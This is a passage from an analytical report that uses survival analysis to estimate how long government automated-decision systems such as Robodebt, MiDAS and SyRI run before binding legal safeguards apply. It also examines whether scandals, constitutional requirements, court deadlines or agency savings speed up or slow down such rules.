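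In the five completed cases, the lag averaged 3.9 years. This is a poor estimate of the typical wait, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Six of the unfinished cases had already lasted longer than the slowest completed one, Washington State's, which took 6.5 years.

Treating all 19 waits as finished gives an average of 6.0 years, which is too low because eight of them had not ended when the count stopped.

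The size of the error from dropping unfinished cases depends on how many are dropped. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients whose true waiting times they knew, then hid when the wait ended for about 31 per cent of them. The true median wait was 25. Dropping the unfinished cases gave 22.1, while the method described below gave 25.1. Among the government systems, 14 of 19 (74 per cent) lack a completed lag, so dropping them is likely to cause a larger error.

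### The survival curve, step by step

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their standard method is the survival curve that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Here, a system "survives" for as long as it runs without a binding safeguard.

The curve changes only when a safeguard begins to apply. At each such time, *n* is the number of systems still waiting just before it and *d* is the number that stop waiting. The fraction that goes on waiting is 1 − d/n, and the curve multiplies these fractions together:

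S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n), over every time up to t at which a safeguard began to apply

When a system drops out without a safeguard, the curve stays level and *n* falls for the later steps. Each system therefore counts for as long as it is known to have lacked a safeguard.

| Years since launch | Safeguard | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Germany | 19 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 3.5 | Michigan | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.884 |
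| 4.3 | Finland | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.816 |
| 5.1 | Hesse | 11 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.742 |
| 6.5 | Washington State | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.649 |

All 19 systems are in the count at launch. Germany's rules applied from the first day, so the curve starts by falling to 18/19. Three newer systems then leave the count, none of them much more than a year after launch: Mobile Fortify, British immigration face scanning and the Australian aged care tool. That leaves 15 when Michigan's law took effect, and 14 of those still had no binding safeguard, so S is 0.947 × 0.933 = 0.884. Robodebt leaves at 3.9 years, so 13 remain for the Finnish step. The British visa tool leaves before the Hesse step, and SyRI and the Dutch childcare model leave before the last one. Canada's triage system has a record that ends the same length of time after launch as Washington's safeguard began, 6.5 years, so by convention it is still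 counted as having no safeguard at that step.

An estimated 65 per cent of systems would still lack binding safeguards 6.5 years after deployment. The estimate stays at that level to the end of the data because no safeguard was recorded after a longer delay.

The median time to a safeguard cannot be calculated, because it is the time at which the curve falls to one half, and this curve never falls that far. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of the same problem, a group of glaucoma patients with no calculable median because the disease did not progress in most of them. The lower quartile can be calculated, and it shows that a quarter of systems had a safeguard within 5.1 years of launch.

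The uncertainty is large. Greenwood's formula for the variance, S² × Σ d/(n(n − d)), gives a standard error of 0.13 and a rough 95 per cent range of 39 to 91 per cent for the final figure. The true median could therefore be as short as 6.5 years or far longer than 15. The flat stretch on the right of the curve is not very reliable, because after ten years it rests on only three systems, those of France, Britain and the FBI. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests cutting such curves off before the end of the data for this reason.

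### Cancelled systems need separate treatment

The method assumes that cases that drop out are as likely to come under a safeguard later as those that stay in. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard calculations are not valid otherwise. A system still in use when its record stops in 2026 may satisfy this assumption, but a cancelled system does not, because software that nobody uses cannot come under a safeguard later.

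Statisticians call cancellation a competing event, and ignoring it can badly distort results. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem cell transplant patients in which researchers estimated a five-year relapse risk of 0.515 when they treated deaths as ordinary dropouts, but 0.316 when they treated death as a competing event. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) make the same general point about cancer research in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*.

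The remedy is to follow one group of systems and record how each one leaves it. At each step, the share of all systems that leave in a given way is the share still running without a safeguard multiplied by d/n, where d is the number leaving in that way and n is the number remaining. Just before the Hesse ruling, for example, the share still running without a safeguard was 0.695 and 11 systems remained, so the ruling accounts for 0.695 × 1/11, or 6.3 per cent of all systems.

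Adding up the steps gives this picture 8.2 years after launch:

- 31 per cent had come under a binding safeguard.
- 40 per cent had ended without one.
- 29 per cent were still running without one.

The share with a safeguard falls only from 35 to 31 per cent. The interpretation of the other 65 per cent changes more, because most of those systems were switched off rather than left running without a safeguard. Withdrawal may protect the people subject to a system as well as a binding safeguard would, at least until the agency buys a replacement.

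### A constant rate

A cruder calculation assumes that every waiting system has the same chance of getting a safeguard in any year. The yearly rate is the number of completed cases divided by the total time that all the systems spent waiting:

5 ÷ 114.6 = 0.044, or 4.4 per cent a year

If that rate stayed constant, half of all systems would have a safeguard after about 16 years (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the rate).

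Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues (2022) explain how to calculate a range for such a rate in *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*. The range covers the underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. In their example, ten relapses in 20 patient-years give a rate of 0.5 and a 95 per cent range of 0.24 to 0.92. The estimate here rests on only five safeguards, so its range is proportionally wider, from 1.4 to 10.2 per cent a year. These limits correspond to median times to adoption of 49 years and 7 years.

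Germany's system had its safeguard on the first day, so it adds a completed lag but no waiting time to the calculation. There is a good argument for leaving it out. Excluding it gives a rate of 4 ÷ 114.6, or 3.5 per cent a year, for systems that launch without a safeguard. Akaishi and colleagues warn that a rate comes out somewhat too high when observation stops at the event, as it does for these systems.

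The data cannot distinguish a constant chance of adopting a safeguard from one that fades as an agency grows used to its software, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. All the completed lags ended within 6.5 years, and six systems went about 27 more years between them beyond that point without a safeguard. This might suggest a fading chance, but a constant chance of 4.4 per cent a year would produce only 1.2 safeguards on average in 27 years, and none about three times in ten.

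Both methods also assume that old and new systems have the same prospects of getting binding safeguards, which is doubtful in Europe. The French score was in use for more than 13 years before the EU adopted the AI Act. A high-risk benefits system that a European agency launches today has a fixed compliance deadline under the Act in 2030.

### How far other counting rules move the answer

Several of the coding decisions could reasonably have gone another way. The next table shows the results recalculated with one rule changed at a time.

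| Counting rule | Completed | Still waiting after 8 years | Median wait | Constant rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 5 of 19 | 65% | Not reached | 4.4% |
| German risk filters replace automated assessments | 5 of 19 | 71% | Not reached | 4.0% |
| San Francisco added, at 1.5 years | 6 of 20 | 61% | Not reached | 5.2% |
| Article 22 covers the French score | 6 of 19 | 52% | Not reached | 5.6% |
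| Adoption (T3) replaces application (T4) | 7 of 19 | 63% | 13.5 years | 6.4% |
| Authorisation laws count | 8 of 19 | 52% | Not reached | 8.5% |
| Internally binding directives count | 9 of 19 | 55% | 9.8 years | 8.1% |

In the German row, the older filters that guide tax staff replace the tax assessments that computers issue alone, and the lag is about ten years. This is the only change that lengthens the lag.

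One court's ruling on the French case could change the results substantially. If the Conseil d'État rules that Article 22 of the GDPR has covered the benefits score since May 2018, the French lag is 7.4 years, counted from the end of 2010. Only five systems were still in the count at that point, so this one safeguard would lower the estimated share of systems without binding safeguards by a fifth. Adding San Francisco as well would make it possible to estimate a median lag, which would also be 7.4 years.

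Using adoption dates shortens the lag by a few months for Michigan and Finland and by over a year for Washington State. It also adds two laws that had passed but did not yet apply. Australia enacted its privacy duty before the aged care tool took its present form, so that lag becomes zero. The EU adopted the AI Act when the French score was 13.5 years old, which counts only if the Act covers the score. The median of 13.5 years comes from that one case, when only one other system was left in the analysis.

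Counting authorisation laws makes governments look quicker, because these laws tend to come at the same time as the system or before it. A decree set up SyRI, and Congress ordered a biometric border system years before the airport cameras were deployed. Australia's Aged Care Act took effect on the day the tool began to determine funding, and Hesse's parliament legalised the police platform after about half a year. With these laws included, four of the 19 lags are zero. But the laws mostly gave agencies powers, so the shorter lags measure how soon legislatures approved the software, not how soon they restrained it.

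Counting internal directives changes the median the most. Canada's directive reached the visa triage after three years, when the department published its assessment. The White House memo's deadline of 3 April 2026 ends the wait for Mobile Fortify, border face matching and the FBI's searches, if the agencies class all three as high-impact. In that case, one memo would supply three of the nine completed cases on a single day. Because the survival curve treats safeguards as independent events, it would look more precise than it is. The memo's date also doesn't show whether the agencies complied.

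Across the counting rules in the table, the share of cases still without binding safeguards after eight years ranges from 52 to 71 per cent, and the yearly rate of adoption from 4.0 to 8.5 per cent. The statistical range for the yearly rate under the main count is wider, at 1.4 to 10.2 per cent, so more cases would help more than better definitions.

### Which cases are missing

Seven of the 19 systems are American and three are British. The others come from the Netherlands, Germany, Australia, France, Finland and Canada. None come from Asia, Africa or Latin America. Some known controversies are also missing, such as England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm and the risk tool Durham's police used to predict reoffending. Governments' own lists are the obvious place to look for more cases, and they have grown quickly.

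The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before. Much of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman told FedScoop was due to a reporting change, without any major change in strategy or use. Without NASA, the increase is 51 per cent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105 per cent because it used a 2024 total of 1,757 instead of the final 2,133.

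Few of the 3,611 entries could be used directly in a count of lags. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the official file, lists 1,040 as deployed, 1,479 as not yet deployed, 440 as pilots and 314 as retired. The list excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB lets agencies consolidate ordinary commercial products instead of reporting each use.

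Following a system over time is also difficult. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some agencies do not give their uses a permanent identifier, so its researchers had to match entries by agency and name, which they managed for just over 1,000. The inventories also omit any use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

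Even less information is available on safeguards. Of 445 high-impact uses, 16 were reported to have an established way to appeal. For each safeguard that AI Analytics checked, about 71 per cent of the uses had no answer, though the safeguard may still exist where the answer is blank. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information that OMB requires. The conditions on these uses come mainly from White House memos, so hardly any would count as completed under the main rule.

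The United Kingdom's official repository of algorithmic transparency records had 59 entries in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's later compilation, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, lists 136 from 73 public bodies. The government met its target of publishing a record for every tool it had identified by the end of 2025, but the target covered only departments, not the public bodies attached to them. The requirement also excludes police forces, so it does not cover the largest British case in the table.

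For some time, outsiders listed more of the government's automated tools than the state did. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), compiled by the legal charity Public Law Project, opened in February 2023 with 41 tools and had 55 by that October. In spring 2024 the official repository still held about six. The charity's list has its own bias, though, because it includes only tools that researchers could find out about.

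The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Many of the 513 participating organisations have published nothing. Amsterdam lists 69 algorithms and Utrecht 45, while Alkmaar has joined but lists none. An empty entry could mean that a city uses no algorithms or that it has not yet described them.

Parliament asked whether registration should become a legal duty. In September 2025 the junior minister responsible answered that it was not yet the right time for one (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, 2025) and asked government auditors to test how complete the register was. The register did not open until 2022, after the childcare benefit model and SyRI had both ended in 2020.

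Public Sector Tech Watch collects examples from across Europe. A copy of the collection, the Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch Latest Dataset Of Selected Cases*, has 1,668 rows, with columns for start and end year. This makes it the most useful of these lists for measuring lags, since the launch date is usually the hardest to find. However, it covers blockchain projects as well as AI, and the European Commission describes it as a work in progress. Its predecessor, the Joint Research Centre's *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021), came with a warning not to treat it as a complete or systematic inventory. The OECD gave a similar warning about the 200 government uses in its *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*.

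Lists of AI also tend to omit simple rule-based software like MiDAS and Robodebt, which caused some of the worst harm.

### Which way famous cases bend the result

The 19 cases are in the table because journalists, auditors, campaigners or judges wrote about them, so the sample is not random, and it is biased in two directions.

Systems tend to become well known after they cause harm, and harm is more likely where safeguards are missing. A tax office that writes its rules before launching software that works attracts no inquiry. Systems with a lag of zero are therefore probably under-represented, which makes the pooled wait look too long. This bias could be large. For example, if 20 uneventful systems (an invented number) with safeguards from the first day were added to the 19 cases, the curve would start at 18/39, or 46 per cent, and the median wait would be zero.

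The other bias concerns systems that did launch without a safeguard. Lawyers, reporters and legislators were watching the ones in the table, but most others are not watched this closely. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that harm or illegality can go undetected when only the systems that visibly fail get attention. If attention speeds up lawmaking, obscure systems wait longer than famous ones, and the pooled wait is too short. Adding 100 unknown systems (again an invented number) that have each run for three years without a safeguard would lower the constant rate from 4.4 to 1.2 per cent a year. The survival curve would hardly change, since all 100 would leave the count before Michigan's law at 3.5 years.

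The table probably overstates how many government systems launch without safeguards and understates how long those systems go without them. Only the second error matters when forecasting the wait for a system already running without a safeguard, so the true wait is probably longer than the pooled estimate.

Secrecy also distorts the results. Alligon and colleagues describe a registry that patients join years after falling ill. Those who die before joining are missing, so the disease looks milder than it is. Similarly, a secret system that an agency quietly dropped in its second year is missing from the cases, while one that lasted long enough to be discovered is counted from its start. The usual correction is to count each case only from the day it became visible. Using the disclosure dates (T1), this lowers the share still waiting after 6.5 years from 65 per cent to about half. It probably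 corrects too much, because a law on a secret system would normally have revealed the system.

Researchers could build a better sample by starting from a list of systems instead of from headlines. They could draw 100 systems at random from the Tech Watch entries with a start year before 2016, discard those that never affected anyone, and trace what happened to the rest. The work would be slow, but it would turn up many of the unremarkable cases that the present table lacks.

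## Do scandals bring binding rules sooner?

Of the five binding safeguards among the 19 cases, only Michigan's followed a scandal over the system itself. Six other scandals have produced no binding safeguard so far, and in five of those cases the agency dropped the software instead. This lends little support to the common belief that governments regulate after something goes badly wrong. Counting by years instead of by cases gives the belief more support, but there are too few cases to settle the question.

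The testable hypothesis is that a system still running without a binding safeguard is more likely to get one in any given year after a scandal than before one. A scandal here is a case in which news media widely reported that a system had wronged people, and the agency had to answer for it in public. This excludes audits that few people noticed and lawsuits over a principle.

### Policy windows and focusing events

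The theory comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems people want solved, solutions specialists have ready, and the political mood. A law becomes possible when somebody joins the three during a brief "policy window". A window can open when an indicator such as the unemployment rate changes, or because of a focusing event, a sudden harm that draws attention away from other issues.

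Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, uses a narrower definition. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He has looked for effects in the two years after an event. Software scandals don't fit this definition well. Robodebt's false debts reached people by letter over many months, and government lawyers had known of the legal problem before the pilot began.

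Birkland stresses that an event does not guarantee change. His book *After Disaster* contrasts two American accidents. Public anger over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. It did no visible damage, and the industry could present it as proof that its backup systems worked. An agency can similarly argue that a wrongly flagged file harmed nobody because an official checked it.

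Even when a legislature acts, it may not address the cause. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Congress mostly passed tougher penalties and funding for school security, which were easy to legislate.

### Evidence from companies, disasters and inquiries

The largest historical test, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), concerns corporate fraud. It uses newspapers and legal records from 26 countries to count 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations between 1800 and 2015. It then applies a Granger test, which checks whether past scandals help to predict new regulation after accounting for past regulation. They did across the whole sample, and the link was statistically significant in 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately.

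The result is a weaker guide to government software for three reasons. The link appeared only after 1946 and disappeared in the early 1970s, although by then scandals and regulations were both so frequent that the test had little power. The regulations include voluntary conventions as well as laws. Regulation also predicted later scandals, significantly so in 15 countries.

The evidence from natural disasters is more discouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' own ratings of their disaster policies in 2007–11 and 2011–15, on a five-point scale covering 22 activities. Countries that had more frequent or deadlier disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile, which was hit unusually hard, reported a large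 improvement, but Australia had far more deaths than normal and reported no change.

About 74 per cent of the countries reported better policies, regardless of the disasters they had experienced. Someone who studied only one country and saw a reform follow a flood would probably have credited the flood. Governments rated themselves, and the ratings do not measure binding law, so the study cannot rule out that disasters lead to particular statutes.

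Public inquiries sit between a scandal and a law, and governments carry out their recommendations unevenly:

- Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six Australian Royal Commissions of this century and concluded that governments had not implemented them extensively.
- The Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Royal Commission releases implementation report* gives a better score for 288 recommendations from 67 earlier inquiries. Governments had carried out 48 per cent in full and 16 per cent in part, and had not carried out 21 per cent.
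- In 2014 the British government accepted 19 of 33 proposals from the House of Lords for improving inquiries themselves. It had implemented none of them by the time of a later Lords report, according to the International Bar Association's *UK parliament report stresses need to implement public inquiry recommendations*.

Individual inquiries can still matter a great deal. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* credits the inquiry into the 1996 shooting at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, with bringing about strong gun control laws. It also notes that an inquiry into the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London recommended better radios for emergency workers, who still lacked them when bombers attacked the city's transport in 2005. The proposed "Hillsborough Law", named after a 1989 football stadium disaster, would oblige British officials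 to be honest with inquiries. Parliament had still not passed it in April 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

A 48 per cent success rate would be high for binding rules on software. Many inquiry recommendations are only for training, guidance or better procedures, which a department can introduce without legislation.

### Why agencies stop using a system

The best collection of evidence on automated systems that governments gave up comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled, paused or banned. They asked experts in each country for cases and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

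| Stage at which the system stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| In development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After officials had put it to use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Of the 31 systems that ended after entering use, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Some systems were in both groups. Fourteen ended without such media coverage, so systems can end without bad publicity.

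The most common reason, in 31 of the 61 cases, was officials' or politicians' own doubt that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26 decisions, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Those 19 include nine city ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, which followed years of campaigning rather than one sudden event.

The study explains why agencies stop AI systems, but it cannot measure how much a scandal raises the chance of that, because it includes only systems that were stopped. About 55 per cent of the systems stopped after use had critical coverage, and nobody knows the share among systems still running. If it were also 55 per cent, coverage would have made no difference. If it were only 10 per cent, coverage would appear to have a very strong effect.

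The researchers also did not set out to record whether a binding rule followed each cancellation. The advance bans are themselves rules, though some police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers. For the other 43 systems, stopping a system and regulating it are separate outcomes. Redden and colleagues point out that the debt systems in Michigan and Australia ran for years while reviews, lawsuits and press reports accumulated.

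### The 19 cases in four groups

| | Binding safeguard | No binding safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Scandal** | MiDAS | Robodebt; Australia's aged care tool; Dutch childcare model; UK visa streaming; LASER; PredPol |
| **No scandal** | German tax assessments; Finnish tax decisions; Hesse's data platform; Washington State's facial recognition | French benefits score; SyRI; UK police facial recognition; UK immigration face scanning; FBI face searches; US border face matching; Mobile Fortify; Canadian visa triage |

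One of the seven systems with a scandal (14 per cent) got a binding safeguard, compared with four of the 12 without a scandal (33 per cent). This difference does not show that scandals slow lawmaking, because if the five safeguards had been distributed at random, the scandal group would have received one or none about 37 per cent of the time.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Mobile Fortify, the French score, SyRI and British police cameras have all attracted lawsuits and hostile coverage, and would count as scandals under a looser definition. Reclassifying all four would leave one safeguard among 11 scandals and four among the eight other cases, which would weaken the case that scandals bring binding rules sooner.

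A more serious flaw is that the table ignores time. Most systems in the scandal group ended soon after the scandal broke, so they had little time to come under a rule. The hypothesis is about the yearly chance of coming under a rule, so a fair comparison splits each system's wait into the time before and after the scandal. MiDAS went 2.0 years after its scandal without a safeguard, Robodebt 2.9 and the aged care tool about 0.6. LASER and PredPol together add 1.1 years, counting from the inspector general's report. The visa tool adds perhaps one year, if its last year counts as the scandal. The Dutch childcare model adds nothing, because the public learned how it had used nationality only after the count for that case had ended.

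That makes about 7.6 years of waiting after a scandal, during which governments adopted one safeguard, a rate of 13 per cent a year. In the other 107 years of waiting they adopted three, or 2.8 per cent a year, leaving out Germany's because it applied from the first day. On this measure, scandals appear to raise the annual chance of adopting a safeguard more than fourfold.

The estimate is very fragile because it depends on Michigan alone. With one event in 7.6 years, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 73 per cent a year. Even if scandals had no effect, the adoption of at least one of the four safeguards would fall within those 7.6 years about one time in four.

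Official findings offer a slightly better test, because 14 of the cases have one and the dates are firmer. After a court, auditor or regulator had criticised a system, two safeguards followed, in Michigan and Finland, over a combined 34 years or so, a rate of 6 per cent a year. Before or without such a finding, there was one safeguard, in Washington State, over about 81 combined years, or 1 per cent a year. The Hesse ruling was both the finding and the safeguard, so it is counted in neither group. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. Findings may well matter more than outrage, since a ruling or a critical audit identifies what is missing and who must supply it.

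### What governments did instead

Only MiDAS had both a scandal and a rule, so delays can't be compared within that group. Its law applied two years after the scandal broke, within Birkland's window. Safeguards followed official findings immediately in Hesse, after 1.2 years in Michigan and after 3.4 years in Finland.

The other scandals led to different responses.

| Case | Scandal | Agency stopped the system | Compensation | Binding safeguard |
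|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | April 2015 | August 2015 (automated accusations only) | Settlement agreed in October 2022 | April 2017 |
| Robodebt | December 2016 | November 2019 | Settlement approved in 2021 | None |
| LASER | March 2019 at the latest | April 2019 | None known | None |
| PredPol | March 2019 at the latest | April 2020 | None known | None |
| UK visa streaming | By August 2020 | August 2020 | None known | None |
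| Dutch childcare model | July 2020 at the latest | 2020 | Still being paid | None |
| Aged care tool | April 2026 | Still in use | None | None |

The quickest response to a scandal is to stop using the system, because an agency can do that without anyone's permission. Compensation takes longer and costs far more. Redress for Robodebt cost Australian taxpayers about $2 billion, according to a figure the University of Technology Sydney published in June (UTS, 2026). Claimants can use the courts to force a government to pay, but they cannot make it introduce a bill, which may be why victims have obtained money more often than binding rules.

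Instead of binding rules, governments often adopt soft law, such as the Dutch register of algorithms and voluntary discrimination test. They also legislate on a narrower fault that the scandal exposed. Robodebt's Royal Commission found that officials had tried to mislead the Ombudsman, and the government responded with a bill that obliges agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigators and makes it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance. The bill came with $2.3 million over four years for handling complaints, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. In August 2025 the government introduced the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025). Better investigation by the Ombudsman may expose the next faulty system sooner, but it does not restrict how agencies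 automate decisions. After Columbine, Congress similarly legislated on the parts of the problem that were easiest to address.

### Could scandals be taking credit for something else?

Whether a system causes a scandal seems to depend more on whether people know it has affected them than on its age. Three of the seven scandals, over MiDAS, Robodebt and the aged care tool, broke within two years of launch. The four systems with the longest lags, the French score, the FBI's searches, British police cameras and face matching at American borders, have had no scandal in the strict sense. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that scandals accompany long lags without causing anything, simply because older systems have had more time to wrong people and journalists have had more time to find out.

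A stronger rival explanation is that reforms were already under way. Birkland notes that conservatives had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Congress had also replaced the old, industry-friendly system of nuclear oversight about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the decline of the American nuclear industry.

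The best way to check whether criticism prompted a binding rule is to see whether a draft existed before the criticism. Canada's directive on automated decisions had already been drafted by then. Michigan's bill followed six months of bad press and, as far as the public record goes, had no earlier draft. But the agency had ended fully automated accusations before anyone introduced the bill, so the law secured a change that officials had already made.

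A scandal can bring a rule sooner by getting a finished bill to a vote, even if it contributes nothing to the bill's content. A draft that predates the scandal therefore does not refute the hypothesis. Kingdon expected solutions to exist already when a policy window opened.

Rules may also lead to scandals. Hail and colleagues suggest that a rule can let regulators identify as wrongful conduct that nobody could previously prosecute. Something similar happened with government software. French campaigners obtained Cnaf's old code under the law on access to documents, and the Dutch regulator used data protection law to expose the use of nationality. Countries with strong general laws of this kind may therefore have more scandals because problems are easier to discover, which would make a simple comparison between countries misleading.

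A reviewer of Culpepper and Lee's work on corporate scandals argues in Prospect magazine that scandals also stop changing policy where public opinion has hardened. The reviewer cites the pair's 2023 survey of 36,000 people in four countries, in which Americans stood out for how certain they were that they understood climate change. Opinion on benefits software has probably not hardened as much, but opinion on immigration has, so a scandal over a visa tool could have less effect on policy.

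### Australia's second scandal

If governments learn from scandals, a country's second scandal should bring a binding rule faster than its first. Australia allows a rough comparison because the aged care tool became controversial less than three years after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt.

Officials and legislators reacted sooner to the aged care tool than to Robodebt. The Robodebt scandal broke about a year after the pilot, and the government took nearly three more years to abandon income averaging. The Ombudsman announced an investigation into the aged care tool less than six months after its launch. In the eighth month, the Senate voted for a human override, and the minister promised a narrower remedy the same day.

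Because of the first scandal, the Ombudsman could also measure the health department against the Royal Commission's recommendations. EconoTimes reports that the government has commissioned an independent review of the tool, due in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee blamed the tool in November for severe delays in care, according to Yesil.

None of this has produced a binding rule on the tool. The government's response applies only to aged care and, as the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament, only to results that are "clearly incorrect". The Medical Republic reported that she called it damage control. Her bill would cover every federal agency and create a public register of automated systems under the Ombudsman. More than a year and a half after the public consultation closed, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General replied that the department was still consulting on a framework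 that would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

Birkland writes that after a focusing event, opponents of change try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to concern about cost. The minister's disputed estimate that the Senate's override would cost billions had that effect, whether or not he meant it to.

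The aged care tool affects older people across the whole country, many of them voters with adult children who can complain for them, and the government lacks a majority in the Senate. Either fact could explain the quicker reaction without any lesson from Robodebt. The Dutch experience is even less encouraging. The student grants agency's biased algorithm became a second scandal after the childcare benefits affair, but in May 2026 the government still declined to make its discrimination test compulsory.

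If Birkland's two years are a fair guide, the Australian window for new rules that opened in April 2026 will close around April 2028. A general statute or an enforceable override in aged care before then would be the first clear sign that a second scandal brings rules sooner than the first. Robodebt's window closed at the end of 2018 without a rule. The Royal Commission reopened it in July 2023, but it produced only the narrow privacy duty of December 2024 before closing again.

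## What else explains short and long lags?

A constitutional duty to legislate first fits the short lags best. All three systems in Finland and Germany came under a binding safeguard, compared with two of the other 16. Court deadlines, agencies' savings and secrecy also explain some of the timing that scandals do not. But each explanation fits some cases badly, and five completed lags are too few to tell the explanations apart.

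### Constitutions that require a statute

In some countries, such as Finland and Germany, officials need a statute before they interfere with people's rights. An agency that wants software to issue decisions therefore has to ask parliament, which can attach conditions when it agrees. If this requirement affects timing, safeguards should come earlier in these countries than in those where ministers can change procedures on their own authority.

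The three lags were 0, 4.3 and 5.1 years. If the five safeguards had been distributed at random among the 19 systems, all three of these systems would have received one only about one time in 100. That figure overstates the evidence for the explanation, because it is easy to find a group that fits after seeing the results. French and Dutch agencies also need a legal basis for much of what they do. With their three systems added, three of the six systems in the group have safeguards, compared with two of the other 13. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

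The kind of rule courts accept as law may matter more than the principle that police need a legal basis to use AI. After the Bridges ruling, a published police policy was enough in Britain, whereas the German constitutional court wanted a legislature to set the limits.

Germany's older tax filters don't fit this explanation well, because they guided staff for about a decade without specific rules. Finland's tax software also ran for years before a law governed it.

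### Rulings with a deadline

A court ruling should lead to a rule sooner if the agency will lose something on a fixed date. Hesse had a deadline and replaced its police data law within five months. Britain had none after the Bridges ruling, and more than six years later it still has no statute on police facial recognition.

Those two rulings come from different legal systems, but rulings can also be compared within Britain. In 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled against the immigration exemption from data rights and gave ministers until the end of January 2022 to fix it. The deadline led them to replace it on time, but the replacement also failed in court.

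A deadline has little effect without a penalty for missing it. For example, the White House budget office issued its AI guidance 29 months after the deadline Congress had set.

Losing a tool speeds up lawmaking only if the government wants the tool back. When the court in The Hague removed SyRI's legal basis at once, a harsher step than setting a deadline, the Dutch government gave up the system instead of writing better rules for it. Judges may also be more willing to allow time when an agency relies heavily on a system, and in those cases a government would hurry even without a deadline.

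### Savings and self-regulation

Automation can save agencies large sums, which gives them a reason to resist rules on their own use of AI. The British government hopes AI will save the public sector £45 billion to £87 billion a year, according to the Open Rights Group, which considers the claim unproven.

California provides the most direct evidence of resistance. Assembly Bill 1018 would make businesses and public agencies tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision, and let people appeal the decision. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill's sponsor postponed it in September 2025, the third session in a row without a law. A month earlier, the Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, had opposed the bill unless legislators exempted the courts' own tools. The council estimated that complying would cost the courts $200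 million to $300 million a year.

In the same letter, the council estimated that abandoning the tools and doing the work by hand would cost $120 million to somewhat over $200 million. By its figures, the safeguards could cost more than the automation saves. The council was asking for an exemption and so had reason to estimate high, but part of its concern was practical. Universities, non-profits and the state developed the courts' tools for assessing defendants before trial, and the council doubted that these developers could afford to meet the bill's requirements. It also warned that defendants would wait longer in jail if staff had to score every case manually.

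A narrower proposal, Senate Bill 1248, also failed. It would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system to make a decision, much as Michigan's law does for fraud findings. The Senate's spending committee held the bill back on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

Industry groups also oppose safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much difference agencies' opposition makes. The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* (2022) describes how supporters of an earlier California bill dropped its rules for private companies because they expected a bill on government systems to be easier to pass. Industry groups then argued that the narrower bill would cost taxpayers millions. Companies that sell software to governments lose out if safeguards make it more expensive, so they and the agencies often want the same outcome.

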